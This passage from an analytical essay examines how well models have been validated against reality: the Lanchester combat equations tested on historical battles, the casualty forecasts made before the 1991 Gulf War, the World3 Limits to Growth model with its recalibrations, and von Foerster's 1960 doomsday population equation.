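The square law did poorly when tested on more battles. Fain (1977), in *The Lanchester Equations and Historical Warfare*, studied 60 short engagements from the Italian campaign of 1943–44, following a method D. Willard used in 1962 on battles from 1618 to 1905. Under the square law, the more a side outnumbers its enemy, the lower its losses should be relative to the enemy's. Under the linear law, the ratio of losses shouldn't depend on numbers. Willard and Fain both found the opposite of what the square law predicts, with a side's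 relative losses tending to rise the more it outnumbered its enemy. In Fain's data the relationship was weak, and it may exist because commanders bring large forces against strong positions. Still, if numbers mattered as much as the square law requires, one would expect to see their effect in the data.

In *Validating Lanchester's square law and other attrition models*, Hartley and Helmbold (1995) used daily data from the Inchon-Seoul campaign of the Korean War to test whether the square law could account for US casualties. They used regression and two statistical criteria that penalise extra parameters. The law did not fit the campaign as a single battle with constant coefficients, but it did fit when they treated the campaign as three successive battles, with new coefficients every six or seven days. A model with constant casualties within each of three periods fitted just as well, so including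 enemy numbers did not improve the fit. Hartley and Helmbold concluded that they had neither proved nor disproved the square law.

By then a much better source was available, a database of the Ardennes campaign of December 1944 and January 1945 with daily figures for both sides. Bracken (1995), in *Lanchester models of the ardennes campaign*, combined soldiers, tanks, armoured carriers and artillery into one weighted measure of strength. Bracken's equations contain the basic laws as special cases:

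dx/dt = −a x^q y^p

dy/dt = −b x^p y^q

Setting p = 1 and q = 0 gives the square law, p = q = 1 gives the linear law, and p = 0 and q = 1 gives the logarithmic law. Bracken added a factor for which side was attacking and used ten of the 33 days because the intensity of the fighting varied. Bracken then searched a grid of parameter values for the smallest error and found that the linear law fit best.

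*Attrition Models of the Ardennes Campaign* (Fricker, 1998) used data from the whole campaign, added air sorties, counted all reinforcements from the start, and estimated the exponents by regression. Neither the linear nor the square law fitted. A side's losses seemed to depend on its own numbers and not on the enemy's, although both laws assume that the enemy's numbers matter. Analysts therefore found support for different laws in the same campaign, depending on the days, forces and method they chose.

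Lucas and Turkes (2004) found out why in *Fitting Lanchester Equations to the Battles of Kursk and Ardennes*. They fitted many versions of the equations to data on the Ardennes and daily data on Kursk, the huge 1943 tank battle between Germany and the Soviet Union. Many combinations of exponents fitted about equally well, so small differences in method could change the best exponents a lot. None of the basic laws fitted well, and none was consistently better than the others. According to Pincombe and colleagues, R² was about 0.1 for all three laws at Kursk, and about 0.3 at best in the Ardennes. These scores are not directly comparable with those for Iwo Jima, because they are for daily losses, which are harder to match than troop totals.

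The equations fit the data better when Dinges (2001), in *Exploring the Validation of Lanchester Equations for the Battle of Kursk*, counted only the units that were fighting each day. R² rose to 0.62 for the linear law and 0.54 for the logarithmic law, but only to 0.29 for the square law. This is reasonable evidence that some of the earlier failures came from counting units that weren't fighting, such as divisions waiting in the rear.

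Pincombe and colleagues found a similar problem at Kursk. Soviet daily losses there closely followed the amount of German small-arms ammunition fired multiplied by the number of Soviet soldiers, with a correlation of 0.89. The linear law would predict this if ammunition fired were used in place of the number of German soldiers. But Lanchester's equations use the number of soldiers to represent the number of shots, and for most of the battle the amount the Germans fired had no relation to how many soldiers they had.

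The Dupuy Institute's *Lanchester equations have been weighed* lists nine tests of the equations since 1975, including those of Fain, Hartley and Helmbold, Bracken, Fricker, Dinges, and Lucas and Turkes. The Institute, an American organisation that compiles data on historical battles, concludes that none of the nine established the square law and that the linear law did little better. It calls the tests separate and independent, but they are less independent than that suggests, because they draw on only four bodies of data. Five use Kursk and three use the Ardennes, including one that uses both. The Institute also has a rival method of estimating casualties. Still, the four bodies of data agree, and the main contrary result comes from Iwo Jima, where half of the data is missing.

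### How switching dates improve a fit

When a single equation fails, an analyst can divide the battle into phases and fit separate coefficients to each. Pincombe and colleagues report that splitting Kursk into four phases raised R² to around 0.8 for all three laws. But a model that predicted the average loss in each phase also had an R² of 0.8. Inchon-Seoul had produced the same result.

Within a phase, the armies' sizes hardly change, so a law about the effect of size can explain almost nothing about how losses vary from day to day. Under the square law, two armies of 100,000 that each inflict daily losses equal to 1% of their own numbers would each lose 1,000 on the first day and 951 on the sixth. A constant estimate of 975 a day would stay within about 2.5% of the law's figures, while real casualties can double from one day to the next. The fit therefore depends mostly on the coefficients,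 each of which is little more than the phase's average loss in another form.

To fit the square law more closely to the battle, *Fitting Lanchester's square law to the Ardennes Campaign* (Hung, Yang and colleagues, 2005) used a factor for attack and defence and a "shift time" at which the equations change. Both ideas are sensible, because attackers and defenders fight differently. But an analyst who picks the shift time that gives the smallest error is using data from the end of the battle to describe its middle. A forecaster would need to know when the next phase will begin and what its coefficients will be, and the equations don't provide either.

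A better test is to apply the coefficients fitted to one battle to a different battle. Dinges reports that Turkes did this for Kursk in an earlier study, using the values that Bracken and Fricker had found for the Ardennes, and that they did not fit. Both were large battles of the same war, fought about 18 months apart, and the German army was in both. If a fitted equation fails between two battles this similar, it seems unlikely to predict a new war.

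### Forecasts made before the 1991 Gulf War

Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, and over the next five months many people published estimates of how many casualties the United States would suffer in driving the Iraqi army out. The Dupuy Institute's *Assessing the 1990-1991 Gulf War Forecasts* (2016) collects the main ones. The estimates by Trevor Dupuy, a retired colonel who had founded his own school of combat modelling, come from The Seattle Times' *Prophets And Losses* (1991).

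| Forecaster | Method | US casualties | US deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon, reported in September 1990 | Computer models, type unclear | 20,000–30,000 | |
| Central Command medical staff, December | Unclear | 20,000 | 7,000 |
| Barry Posen, November | Casualty rates from 1944, 1967 and 1973 | 4,000–10,000 | 1,000 in the low case |
| Joshua Epstein, December | Own model, not Lanchester | 3,344–16,059 | 1,049–4,136 |
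| Trevor Dupuy, December | Own model, not Lanchester | Up to 15,000 | At least 1,300 |
| John Mearsheimer, January 1991 | Judgement of both armies' quality | | Under 1,000 |
| Outcome | | 615 | 148 |

The outcome comes from the Department of Defense's *Principal Wars in Which the United States Participated* and excludes 235 deaths from accidents and other causes. The lowest total in the table was more than five times too high, and the Pentagon's was more than 30 times too high. *Victory Misunderstood* (Biddle 1996) found that every published forecast overestimated losses, most by more than a factor of ten. Mearsheimer, a political scientist who used no equations, came closest. His "under 1,000" was correct as an upper limit but would have been far too high as an estimate.

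None of the forecasters known by name used Lanchester's equations. Epstein had designed a model to replace them, and The Dupuy Institute's *Forecasting the 1990-1991 Gulf War* (2016) records that Dupuy's forecast came from two models of his own. The Pentagon may have used Lanchester's equations, since they were common in its models, but nobody seems to have established this. The Gulf War is therefore evidence about combat models in general, not about the square law.

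Epstein's model was elaborate. *Computer Models Leave U.S. Leaders Sure of Victory* (Jacky, 1990) repeats a newspaper account of how it worked. Army analysts rated ten types of weapon for effectiveness, and experienced commanders decided how much each type should count. The weapons of one American armoured division added up to one unit of strength. The US-led forces had 17.6 units and the Iraqis had about the same, but the Iraqis had only 2.3 units where the main attack would come. The model predicted an 18-day war. Posen took casualty rates from earlier wars and got a similar but narrower range, whose upper end was closer to the outcome, so the model did not beat this simple baseline on total casualties.

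The Pentagon's September figure is partly excusable because it probably assumed a frontal attack on Kuwait by one army corps and a force of marines. The Bush administration instead approved a larger attack around the Iraqi flank, partly out of concern about casualties, so the forecast may have helped to prevent the losses it predicted. But the change of plan doesn't excuse the later estimates. In mid-February, with the new plan in place and after a month of bombing, the army's personnel command still expected 20,000 casualties in the first five days of combat.

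Epstein had a different defence. According to The Seattle Times, he said that his was "a model of war" and did not cover this case because the Iraqis had not resisted. Many Iraqi conscripts did surrender without a fight, but this is a weak defence of a forecast, because whether the enemy would fight was one of the main things people wanted to know. Like Richardson's escape clause about countries that stop to think, it could also excuse almost any failure as a case where the model didn't apply.

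Biddle disputes the facts as well. By a cautious count, Iraqi units with at least 600 tanks and 600 other armoured vehicles stood and fought. In one of these engagements, the Battle of 73 Easting, the Americans destroyed 113 armoured vehicles and lost one crew member to Iraqi fire. US marines with tanks from the 1960s also had few losses, so new technology can't be the whole explanation either. Biddle argues that Iraqi mistakes allowed modern weapons to work as well as they do on a test range, and that neither the mistakes nor the weapons would have been enough alone. In Lanchester's terms, a soldier's effectiveness depended on the enemy's mistakes, so it couldn't have been estimated by fitting the equations to earlier battles.

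The errors had practical effects. Commanders stocked 60 days of supplies for a ground war that lasted about four days, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Doomsday for War Forecasts* (1991). Government Executive's *Pentagon war game simulations grow more complex* (2001) describes American units that advanced too cautiously because their models and training exercises had led them to expect an enemy who would fight to the death. The same modellers had predicted the air campaign well. Physics largely determines whether a stealth aircraft can evade radar, but not whether a frightened conscript will stay in a trench.

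Some of the public forecasts may not have been sincere, so their accuracy reflects the forecasters' honesty as well as their skill. The strategist Edward Luttwak had told the Senate that thousands of Americans would die in a ground invasion. He later told The Seattle Times that he had never intended to give his real forecast, because he wanted the military to rely on air power: "As an advocate, you only make forecasts when they are conducive to your advocacy."

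Anderson, an army officer, found in the thesis *Forecasting Approaches in Operations Desert Shield and Desert Storm* that planners at Third Army greatly overestimated both casualties and the length of the war, and that forecasts from Dupuy's models, which relied heavily on past battles, were far more accurate. This is some evidence for using historical data, although Dupuy's minimum of 1,300 deaths was still almost nine times the actual number.

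### What the equations have in their favour

The argument for concentrating forces does not depend on any of these fits. If soldiers can all aim at the enemy and change targets freely, the square law implies that sending them into battle in small groups wastes them, whatever the exact coefficients are. A commander can check whether those conditions hold in a particular place. This use of the law relies only on the direction of the effect, so it requires much less trust than a casualty forecast does.

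Lanchester meant the square law only for aimed modern fire and had the linear law for other cases. The Dupuy Institute maintains that he did not think the equations applied to ground combat at all. Engel likewise advised analysts to choose the equation that suits the type of battle. This is reasonable if they choose before seeing the casualties, but choosing afterward gives them another free parameter.

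Willard pointed out that a large battle consists of many small fights, some closer to the square law and some closer to the linear law. A poor fit to Kursk as a whole therefore doesn't show that the square law fails for two platoons in the open. This is a fair point, but it doesn't justify applying the law to entire armies, as the military has often done.

The most encouraging result Fain cites is from a 1970 study that simulated battles of the Korean War and made the simulated units follow the tactics that the real ones had used. Simulated casualties came within 1% to 13% of the real figures. But Fain adds in a note that the method of calculating the killing rates forced the simulation to match at the beginning and end of each battle, so only the middle was a test. A forecaster also wouldn't know the tactics in advance. Fain sensibly concluded that tactics matter a great deal and that analysts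 had paid them too little attention.

### Why armed forces kept using them

For a long time there was little data to test the equations against. Modellers built them into American simulations of ground combat in the late 1960s and early 1970s, but the Ardennes database dates from 1989 and the Kursk database from 1996. When Fain's first analysis went against the equations, Fain tried again, partly because they were "so convenient analytically" and so widely used. Pincombe and colleagues count more than 700 theoretical developments of the equations in about 90 years, but no successful validation for complex land battles.

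People in defence complained about this repeatedly. The Dupuy Institute traces the complaints to a 1972 survey for RAND, in which Martin Shubik and Garry Brewer found that most military models rested on very little basic research. They were willing to cut spending on models to fund more of that research. GAO's *Models, Data, And War* (1980), a critique by the US government's auditors, put the cost of the Defense Department's quantitative studies at about $250 million a year.

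The best-known criticism is a RAND white paper by Davis and Blumenthal (1991), who wrote that the US Defense Department was building its models on "a base of sand". They drafted it in March 1990, before Iraq invaded Kuwait, and called the department's way of developing and using models "fatally flawed". They thought interest in computer technology had crowded out interest in whether the models were right, and they proposed a new office to fund basic research on combat. The Gulf War forecasts soon became an example of the problem, but the department did not overhaul its modelling. Years later, The Dupuy Institute wrote that the US Army still had neither an approved tool nor a formal method for estimating casualties.

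Budgets and habit explain part of this. Christopher Lawrence, the Institute's president, recalls officials in 1987 arguing that they had no time or money for validation, though defence budgets were generous then. A less cynical explanation is that planners have to order hospital beds and replacement troops whether or not a good model exists, and an equation at least gives every department the same number to work from. In Hodges's terms, that is a bookkeeping use, and it becomes a problem when someone treats the number as a forecast.

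In 2017 the Institute wrote that the Joint Theater Level Simulation, a current American model, still used Lanchester's equations for ground combat. Three army analysts, Jonathan Alt, Christopher Morey and Larry Larimer, replied in 2018 in the journal *Phalanx* that military simulations follow strict Defense Department standards for validation. Lawrence answered that having standards doesn't show that the models have been tested. His 1997 review had found only five combat models that anyone had validated, and by 2005 the only addition was some work on the Institute's own model. He asked to see the reports of any validations since then. The Institute has an interest in the argument, since it compiles the kind of data it wants others to use. But unless the reports are secret, publishing them would be an easy way to prove it wrong.

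## Finding which assumptions produce the result: the Limits to Growth model

*The Limits to Growth* (1972) described World3, a computer model of the whole world that a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) built for the Club of Rome, an international group worried about global problems. In the model's best-known run, industry, food production and population grow into the 21st century and then fall steeply. The book sold 10 million copies, and people still argue about whether the world is following that run. Analysts of combat could compare several battles, but a model of the whole world has only one history to match, and the part that mattered had not happened yet when the book came out. Even so, we can already find out which of the model's assumptions cause the collapse.

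### How World3 works

The method came from Jay Forrester, an MIT engineer who had applied control engineering's ideas about feedback to companies and cities. He sketched a first world model on the flight home from a Club of Rome meeting in 1970. Dennis Meadows, a former student of Forrester's, led the team that produced World3.

World3 runs from 1900 to 2100 and covers population, agriculture, industry, non-renewable resources and pollution. Brian Hayes, who rebuilt the program line by line for American Scientist, counted about 150 equations. Only 12 of them track stocks such as people, farmland and factories, and another 21 set the flows into and out of those stocks. Bookkeeping constrains these 33 equations. Population, for example, can change only through births and deaths. The rest link one part of the model to another and can take almost any form. The program also contains more than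 400 constants. World3 is large for a toy model, but it makes a toy model's simplifications, treating the world as a single region and coal, iron and diamonds as one resource.

Two feedback loops drive growth in the model. More people have more children, and more factories produce more goods, some of which are used to build new factories. Other loops slow growth. As resources become scarce, extracting them takes more capital, which leaves less for farms and new factories. Pollution lowers harvests and shortens lives.

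A limit alone doesn't cause a collapse. The logistic curve levels off smoothly because growth responds at once to how close x is to its ceiling. Suppose that it responds instead to where x was ten years earlier:

dx/dt = 0.1x(t)(1 − x(t − 10)/1000)

Now x keeps growing for ten years after it reaches the ceiling. Starting from 1, it passes 1,000 in about year 75 and peaks near 1,280 in year 85. It then falls below 1,000 and eventually settles at 1,000. World3 has many such delays, including one of 20 years between the release of pollution and its effects.

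In this equation, the ceiling stays the same when x overshoots it, so x can settle there. In World3, overshooting lowers the ceiling, because industry uses up nonrenewable resources and intensive farming erodes the soil. Population and industry then have to fall below the level they could once have sustained.

### The assumptions behind the collapse

In the standard run, the best-known run in the book, resource depletion starts the collapse. *A Comparison of the Limits to Growth with Thirty Years of Reality* (Turner, 2008) gives the main numbers. The MIT team's lowest estimate of the 1970 stock was enough for 250 years of use at that year's rate. Extraction takes 5% of industrial capital until nearly half the stock is gone, then a steeply rising share that reaches 60% when a quarter of the stock is left.

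If use grows at a rate g, a stock worth S years of 1970 use lasts for

T = ln(1 + gS)/g

years. Putting half or three-quarters of the stock into the formula gives the dates at which half or a quarter remains. The table uses only this formula and nothing else from World3.

| Stock, in years of 1970 use | Yearly growth in use | Half left | A quarter left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 4% | 2015 | 2024 |
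| 500 | 4% | 2030 | 2039 |
| 2,500 | 4% | 2068 | 2078 |
| 250 | 2% | 2033 | 2048 |
| 250 | 0 | 2095 | 2158 |
| 250 | −1% | Never | Never |

In the top row, the share of capital used for extraction rises from 5% to 60% in nine years. Someone watching such a world in 2010 would see almost no sign of trouble.

The size of the resource stock matters little, since multiplying it by ten delays the crisis by only 54 years. Turner reports a similar result from the MIT team's own sensitivity analysis. As long as resource use grew by about 4% a year, even large errors in estimating the capital needed for extraction barely changed the date when costs began to rise.

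The growth in use matters far more. If use stays constant, at least a quarter of the stock remains when the model's run ends. If use falls by 1% a year, people will only ever use as much as 100 years of use at the initial rate, and more than half of the stock stays in the ground. The crisis would therefore look almost inevitable in a sensitivity analysis that varied the stock but kept 4% growth, but it could disappear in one that varied the growth.

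World3 has other limits besides resources. When the team doubled the resource stock, industry grew for longer and pollution caused the collapse instead. In a "comprehensive technology" run, the team made resources effectively unlimited, recycled 75% of materials, cut pollution from production to a quarter of its 1970 level and doubled crop yields, but the collapse still happened late in the 21st century. The team avoided it in a "stabilized world" run by adding social changes, such as two-child families and a deliberate limit on industrial growth.

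The technology run's assumptions are less optimistic than they look, because the improvements happen once while the economy keeps growing. At 4% growth, output quadruples in 35 years, which cancels out a fourfold cut in pollution per unit of output.

### A scenario read as a prediction

*The Limits to Growth* called its graphs predictions "only in the most limited sense of the word". They were meant to show patterns of behaviour, such as overshoot and collapse, rather than the value of any variable in a given year. The press was less careful. An article reprinted in a computing magazine was headlined *Doomsday, Says MIT Computer, May Be Just 100 Years Away* (1976).

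Critics later claimed that the book had predicted collapse by 2000, and the United Nations Environment Programme repeated this in 2002. Turner shows that the claim is false, because the world economy is still growing in 2000 in every run the book published. Some critics had used one column of a table, which listed how long known reserves would last, and ignored the next column, which allowed for larger reserves.

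The modellers were partly responsible for the confusion. The book also states that if growth trends continue unchanged, the world will reach its limits within a hundred years. Forrester told a committee of the US Congress that cutting investment in industry and food production was a way to slow population growth. Advice that drastic needs a model that is right about the world, not just one that illustrates feedback. *Modelling Complexity for Policy* (2013) describes World3 as an exploratory model that people presented and criticised as if it were predictive.

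### The early critics and the replies

The economist William Nordhaus attacked Forrester's method in a 1973 paper subtitled "measurements without data". He complained that Forrester had written down relationships between quantities without estimating them from observations. Ugo Bardi, an Italian chemist and defender of the book, points out that the direct target was Forrester's earlier model, but that the attack also applied to World3. Nordhaus published another critique in 1992, and Turner (2014) objects that in it he judged equations in isolation and ignored the feedback between them.

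Feedback can dampen the effect of a bad equation, but it can also amplify it, so the modeller still needs evidence for the equation. Hayes gives the example of life expectancy in World3, which the model calculates by multiplying together the effects of health services, nutrition, pollution and crowding. If health services fell to zero, multiplying the effects would reduce life expectancy to zero as well, whereas adding them would not. The team prevented absurd results by keeping life expectancy between 20 and 80 years. Multiplying may be reasonable, but it is one of many choices that the graphs don't show.

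According to Creative Computing, Dennis Meadows replied to such criticism that the numbers were good because the model fitted actual trends from 1900 to 1970. But the team had calibrated the model on those years. With more than 400 constants available, matching 70 years of fairly smooth growth isn't much of a test.

In 1973, a group at the University of Sussex published *Models of Doom*, a critique of *The Limits to Growth*. One of its main arguments was that World3's assumptions understated people's ability to solve problems with technology. The modellers replied that several of their scenarios assumed much faster technical progress than in the past, and that growth still ended in decline.

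The modellers' own later work partly supports the critics. For the 2004 edition, they changed the model so that technology keeps improving in response to problems. *Update to limits to growth* (Herrington 2021) reports that the technology scenario now assumes progress of 4% a year and ends in moderate declines, caused by the cost of the technology, without a collapse. Continuing progress therefore removed the collapse, as the arithmetic of one-off improvements suggests it would. But progress that fast may not be plausible. The scenario has pollution emissions falling by 48% between 2000 and 2040, which Herrington thinks is unrealistic for carbon dioxide.

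The Sussex group also showed that World3 could not run backwards from 1900 into the 19th century. Turner replies that a model doesn't need to run backwards to run forwards properly, and this seems right. If a process shrinks differences by 10% a year, two starting points that differ by 1 will differ by only 0.05 after 30 years. Running the same equation backwards for 30 years turns a difference of 1 into 20, so small errors in the 1900 data would ruin the reconstruction. Running the model forwards from 1850 would be a fairer test, but someone would have to estimate the capital, pollution and resources of 1850.

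Other economists, including Robert Solow, objected that World3 has no prices. When a metal becomes scarce, its price rises, and people use less of it or switch to something else. This matters because it concerns the growth of resource use, the assumption that mattered most in the table. Herrington replies that prices leave out much of the damage from pollution and depletion, and that subsidies to fossil fuels, including untaxed damage, amount to 6.4% of the world's economic output. That is a good answer for pollution, which is often free to the polluter, but a weaker one for metals and fuels, which people have to buy.

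The critique most relevant to sensitivity analysis is Vermeulen and De Jongh (1976), in *Parameter sensitivity of the Limits to Growth world model*. They found that fairly small changes to some parameters could greatly alter the path of a run. A simplified version of the model's industrial loop shows how this can happen. Suppose that $3 of factories produce $1 of goods a year, a third of the goods become new factories, and factories last 14 years. Industrial capital then grows each year by

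(1/3)/3 − 1/14 = 11.1% − 7.1% = 4.0%

If the reinvested share falls by 10%, the capital needed for each dollar of goods rises by 10%, and the factories' life shortens by 10%, growth drops to 9.1% − 7.9% = 1.2%. If resource use grows at the same rate as industry, the stock falls to a quarter in 2070 instead of 2024. These small changes have a large effect because growth is the difference between two larger numbers.

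This example is somewhat unfair because errors of 10% would not usually all push in the same direction, but the uncertainty in many of World3's constants was probably larger than 10%. Herrington reports that Turner later repeated the critics' runs and confirmed that the model was sensitive to the changes, but found that it still produced overshoot and collapse. If so, the pattern of overshoot and collapse is more trustworthy than the predicted date, at least if the equations stay the same.

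### Comparisons with data

By the 2000s there was enough new data to compare with the original runs. The main comparisons used different versions of the model and different scenarios. The last column of the table shows the recalibration from *Recalibration of limits to growth* (Nebel, Kling and colleagues, 2023).

| | Turner, 2008 | Herrington, 2021 | Nebel and colleagues, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
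| Version of World3 | 1970s | 2004 | 2004 |
| Main period of data | 1970–2000 | 1990 to 2015–2020 | Last 50 years |
| Variables | 8 | 10 | 8 |
| Closest original scenario | Standard run | Comprehensive technology, then doubled resources | Standard run, narrowly |

All three used the normalised root mean square deviation, which is the square root of the average squared gap between model and data, divided by the average of the data. A score of 0.2 means the typical error is about a fifth of the quantity's average value.

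Turner compared the model's runs with observed data on population, birth and death rates, resources, pollution, and food, services and industrial output per person. The standard run fitted best by a clear margin, with errors below 20% for everything except the death rate. This was an out-of-sample test, since the team had published the runs before the events, and many forecasts from the 1970s would have done worse.

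But 20% is a generous standard for quantities that change slowly. If a quantity rises steadily by 30% over the period, a forecast of no change has an error of about 16%. Turner compared the scenarios with each other and not with a simple baseline, so it is hard to know how much of the fit is due to the model's feedback loops.

In World3's standard run, birth and death rates both fell more slowly than they did in reality, but the two errors cancelled and total population came out almost exactly right. This is a counterexample to Turner's sensible argument that a serious flaw in the model would have spread through its many connections and spoiled the fit elsewhere.

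Resources are a bigger problem, because their depletion causes the collapse in the standard run. Turner used fossil fuels to represent resources and estimated that 76% to 91% of the original stock remained in 2000. In World3, extraction takes 5% of capital at either level. The mechanism that ends growth had therefore not started, so thirty years of good agreement could not test it.

The choice of scenarios also limits what the comparison can show. The technology and stabilized runs did poorly largely because they assume policies that the world didn't adopt. Most critics of the book believed that business as usual would continue without a collapse, and neither run represents that scenario.

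Herrington added human welfare and the ecological footprint, a measure of people's demands on land and resources, and included the run with doubled resources. The technology run was the closest fit or tied for closest on seven of the ten variables, the doubled-resources run on six, the standard run on four and the stabilized world on three. In the Club of Rome's *Data check on the world model that forecast global collapse* (2021), Herrington called the close fit of all four scenarios a testament to the accuracy of World3.

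It is hard to agree, because the good fit doesn't show which future to expect. All four scenarios fit because they nearly coincide until about 2020, as Herrington acknowledges, yet one ends in collapse from scarcity, another in collapse from pollution, a third in moderate decline and the last in stability. A good fit also couldn't distinguish the logistic and exponential curves in their first twenty years. Some of the fit also comes from scaling, since Herrington set several data series equal to the model in 1990.

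Herrington's figures contain one early test of the turn. They compare how much each variable changed in the model and in reality over the last five years of data. In the standard run, industrial output per person had roughly stopped growing, while the real figure kept rising. Food per person moved in the opposite direction from the real figure in all four scenarios. Herrington rightly warns that the percentages in this comparison become inflated when a variable barely moves, but inflation can't reverse the direction of a change. Five years is a short time and the errors in level were still modest, but the real data did not yet show the turns that had begun in the model.

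### What recalibration changed

Nebel and colleagues looked for the parameter values that would make the 2004 version fit the data best. They selected 35 parameters and had a computer repeatedly adjust them, one at a time, to reduce a weighted average of the errors for eight variables. The average error was 18% lower than in the standard run. Growth still ended in collapse because of resource depletion.

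The fit improved for some variables but became worse for food, welfare and resources, and the error for welfare doubled. The worse fit for resources is awkward because resource depletion causes the collapse in this run. Nebel and colleagues acknowledge that the data are least accurate for resources and pollution, the two possible causes of collapse.

Some of the new parameter values are also odd:

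| Parameter | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime of industrial capital | 2 years | 15.2 years |
| Delay before pollution takes effect | 20 years | 116 years |
| Time to develop urban and industrial land | 10 years | 0.5 years |
| Share of working-age people in the labour force | 75% | 102% |
| Initial resources, in trillions of units | 1.0 | 1.3 |

The first row may be a mistake in the table, since two years is far too short for factories and machines. A labour force larger than the working-age population is impossible. The fitting procedure could still select this value because it reduced the total error, which suggests that the parameter was compensating for a fault elsewhere in the model. The change in the pollution delay moved peak pollution by about 50 years, but the data so far cannot confirm a delay of 116 years.

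The answer also depended on where the search began, which is another identification problem. Starting with twice the resources led to a different final estimate of resources and a slightly better fit than starting from the standard value. Every version Nebel and colleagues tried still collapsed, which they take as a sign of robustness. But they changed only the numbers and kept the equations, so they did not test whether prices or a different response to scarcity would prevent the collapse.

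### When the peak is supposed to come

Warm's self-published article *A New Calculation of Global Trends. Are we Close to Collapse?* (2026) lists when industrial output peaks in successive versions of the model. Most of the dates are approximate readings from graphs.

| Version | Standard resources | Doubled resources |
|---|---|---|
| 1972 book | 2010 | 2025 |
| MIT team's technical report, 1974 | 2018 | 2035 |
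| 2004 version, as used by Herrington | 2020 | 2035 |

The date in the standard run moved by eight years between the book and the technical report, which were published only two years apart. In their 2023 recalibration, Nebel and colleagues put the peak in about 2023 and the collapse between 2024 and 2030, but they caution that nobody can rely on the timing of the peak.

Some readers have relied on it anyway. In *Are we on the Edge of Collapse?*, Bardi (2025) repeats that models are not predictions, but then suggests that people may soon be able to forecast a collapse as they forecast the path of a tropical storm. Storm forecasters have well-understood physics and thousands of past storms to learn from, while World3 has not yet predicted a turning point correctly.

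Warm, who also expects a decline, compared the 2023 run with later events. The run showed a significant slump in industry by 2025 at the latest, which did not occur. Warm attributes the error to economic data distorted by the COVID-19 pandemic, and raised the initial resources from 1.3 to 1.55 trillion to match the world's production of motor vehicles. In the new run, industry peaks at about the time the article appeared.

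The explanation could be right, since the pandemic did disrupt the figures. But changing a parameter after a missed date uses the test data to calibrate the model, a practice that Oreskes and colleagues criticised in hydrology. As long as industry keeps growing, refitting the model to new data will tend to push the peak later. Motor vehicles are also a narrow measure of world industry, and their production could level off because most people who can afford a car already have one.

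Warm admits that three resource values could fit, depending on how vehicle production develops between 2026 and 2028. Data from those years may rule out some versions of the model, but a fall in production would not show that scarcity had caused it. Even if the model dated the peak correctly, that would not confirm the steep decline it predicts afterwards. Nebel and colleagues consider World3's relationships valid only while growth continues, because they expect people to reorganise their economies once a collapse begins.

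## Deciding where a growth equation stops holding: the population forecast for 2026

World3 may describe the world only while growth continues, but nothing in the program indicates when it stops applying. Some simpler equations must at least fail before a known date, because their solutions become infinite on that date. The best-known example, an equation published in 1960, predicted an infinite world population on Friday, 13 November 2026, when the actual population was about 8.3 billion.

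### A population that grows faster as it gets larger

Ecologists usually assume that crowding slows growth, as in the logistic curve. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, argued that people might be an exception, because they can communicate and so form coalitions against nature instead of competing with one another. Heinz von Foerster was a physicist, and all three worked in electrical engineering at the University of Illinois. They let the growth rate rise with the population N. With the numbers they fitted, the equation is

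dN/dt = cN^2.01

and its solution is

N = 179 billion/(2026.87 − t)^0.99

where t is the year. Population is almost inversely proportional to the time remaining, so it doubles each time the remaining time halves.

Von Foerster and his colleagues found the three numbers in the solution by fitting 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, with a typical error of about 7%. The forecast date, 13 November 2026, was uncertain by 5.5 years either way, so naming a day was a joke. The fitted value does fall in mid-November, and 13 November was von Foerster's birthday, according to Sciencing's *How A 1960's Physicist Predicted The World Is Going To End*.

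Two other constants in the paper do not follow from these three. Von Foerster and colleagues give the doubling time as 0.445 of the time remaining, but their formula gives 0.503. They give c as 5.5 × 10⁻¹², but it should be about 4.3 × 10⁻¹². They seem to have rounded an exponent of 0.99 to 1 in calculating it. The forecast doesn't use either number, but starting from the equation's population for 1960 and using the printed c would give an infinite population in about 2012.

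TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* explained that von Foerster wanted to show, in an attention-getting way, that a population growing at an accelerating rate is heading for trouble. He did not expect an infinite population. The paper called for a "peoplo-stat" to hold population steady by roughly halving the birth rate. Like Richardson's equations, it was partly a warning, but it also made a claim about how long the equation would hold. Technology had kept up with population for over 100 generations, and von Foerster and colleagues had "considerable confidence" that it would do so for at least three more.

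### How the forecast did

The table compares the equation with actual population, in billions. World population grew by about a fifth in the 1950s, from 2.5 to 3.0 billion, and the baseline assumes that it kept growing by a fifth every decade.

| Year | Equation | Actual | Baseline | Yearly growth in the equation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 1.5% |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 | 3.9 | 1.9% |
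| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 | 6.2 | 3.7% |
| 2005 | 8.4 | 6.5 | 6.8 | 4.5% |
| 2020 | 27 | 7.8 | 9.0 | 14% |

For decades the forecast looked too low. When Keyfitz (1977) wrote in *Population of the World and Its Regions, 1975-2050* that the world was passing 4 billion people, the equation gave about 3.7 billion. Umpleby's *Papers on World Population* lists a 1987 letter to *Science* titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". Willms pointed out in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that population was still ahead in 1994, halfway to the forecast date. But by the time Dahl (2005) gave the total as 6.5 billion in *Population Equation*, the equation's figure was 30% too high.

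The good match in the 1990s was largely luck. The equation started about 7% too low. Deaths fell quickly after the Second World War while births stayed high, so the population rose further above the curve. Population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968, when the equation gave 1.7%, and then slowed. The equation's growth rate kept rising, so its total caught up with the actual population in the mid-1990s, when the two were growing at very different rates.

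Comparing growth rates instead of totals would have revealed the problem much sooner. By 1980 the equation predicted growth of 2.1% and rising, while actual growth was already below its peak. The total still passed the test 14 years later, because it adds up all past growth and so responds slowly to a change. The baseline did better than the equation at every later date in the table, so the equation's acceleration did not improve the forecast even in its good years.

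### What broke it, and who saw it coming

The equation failed because people chose to have fewer children. *Ecology of the Anthropocene signals hope for consciously managing the planetary ecosystem* (Lehman, Loberg and colleagues, 2021) plots the growth rate of world population against its size. The points follow a rising line for 12,000 years, with dips for plagues and wars, and then a falling line after the mid-1960s. Lehman and colleagues link the change to lower child mortality, new methods of birth control, more women in the workforce and longer education. Shortages of food or space, the usual limits in ecology, played little part.

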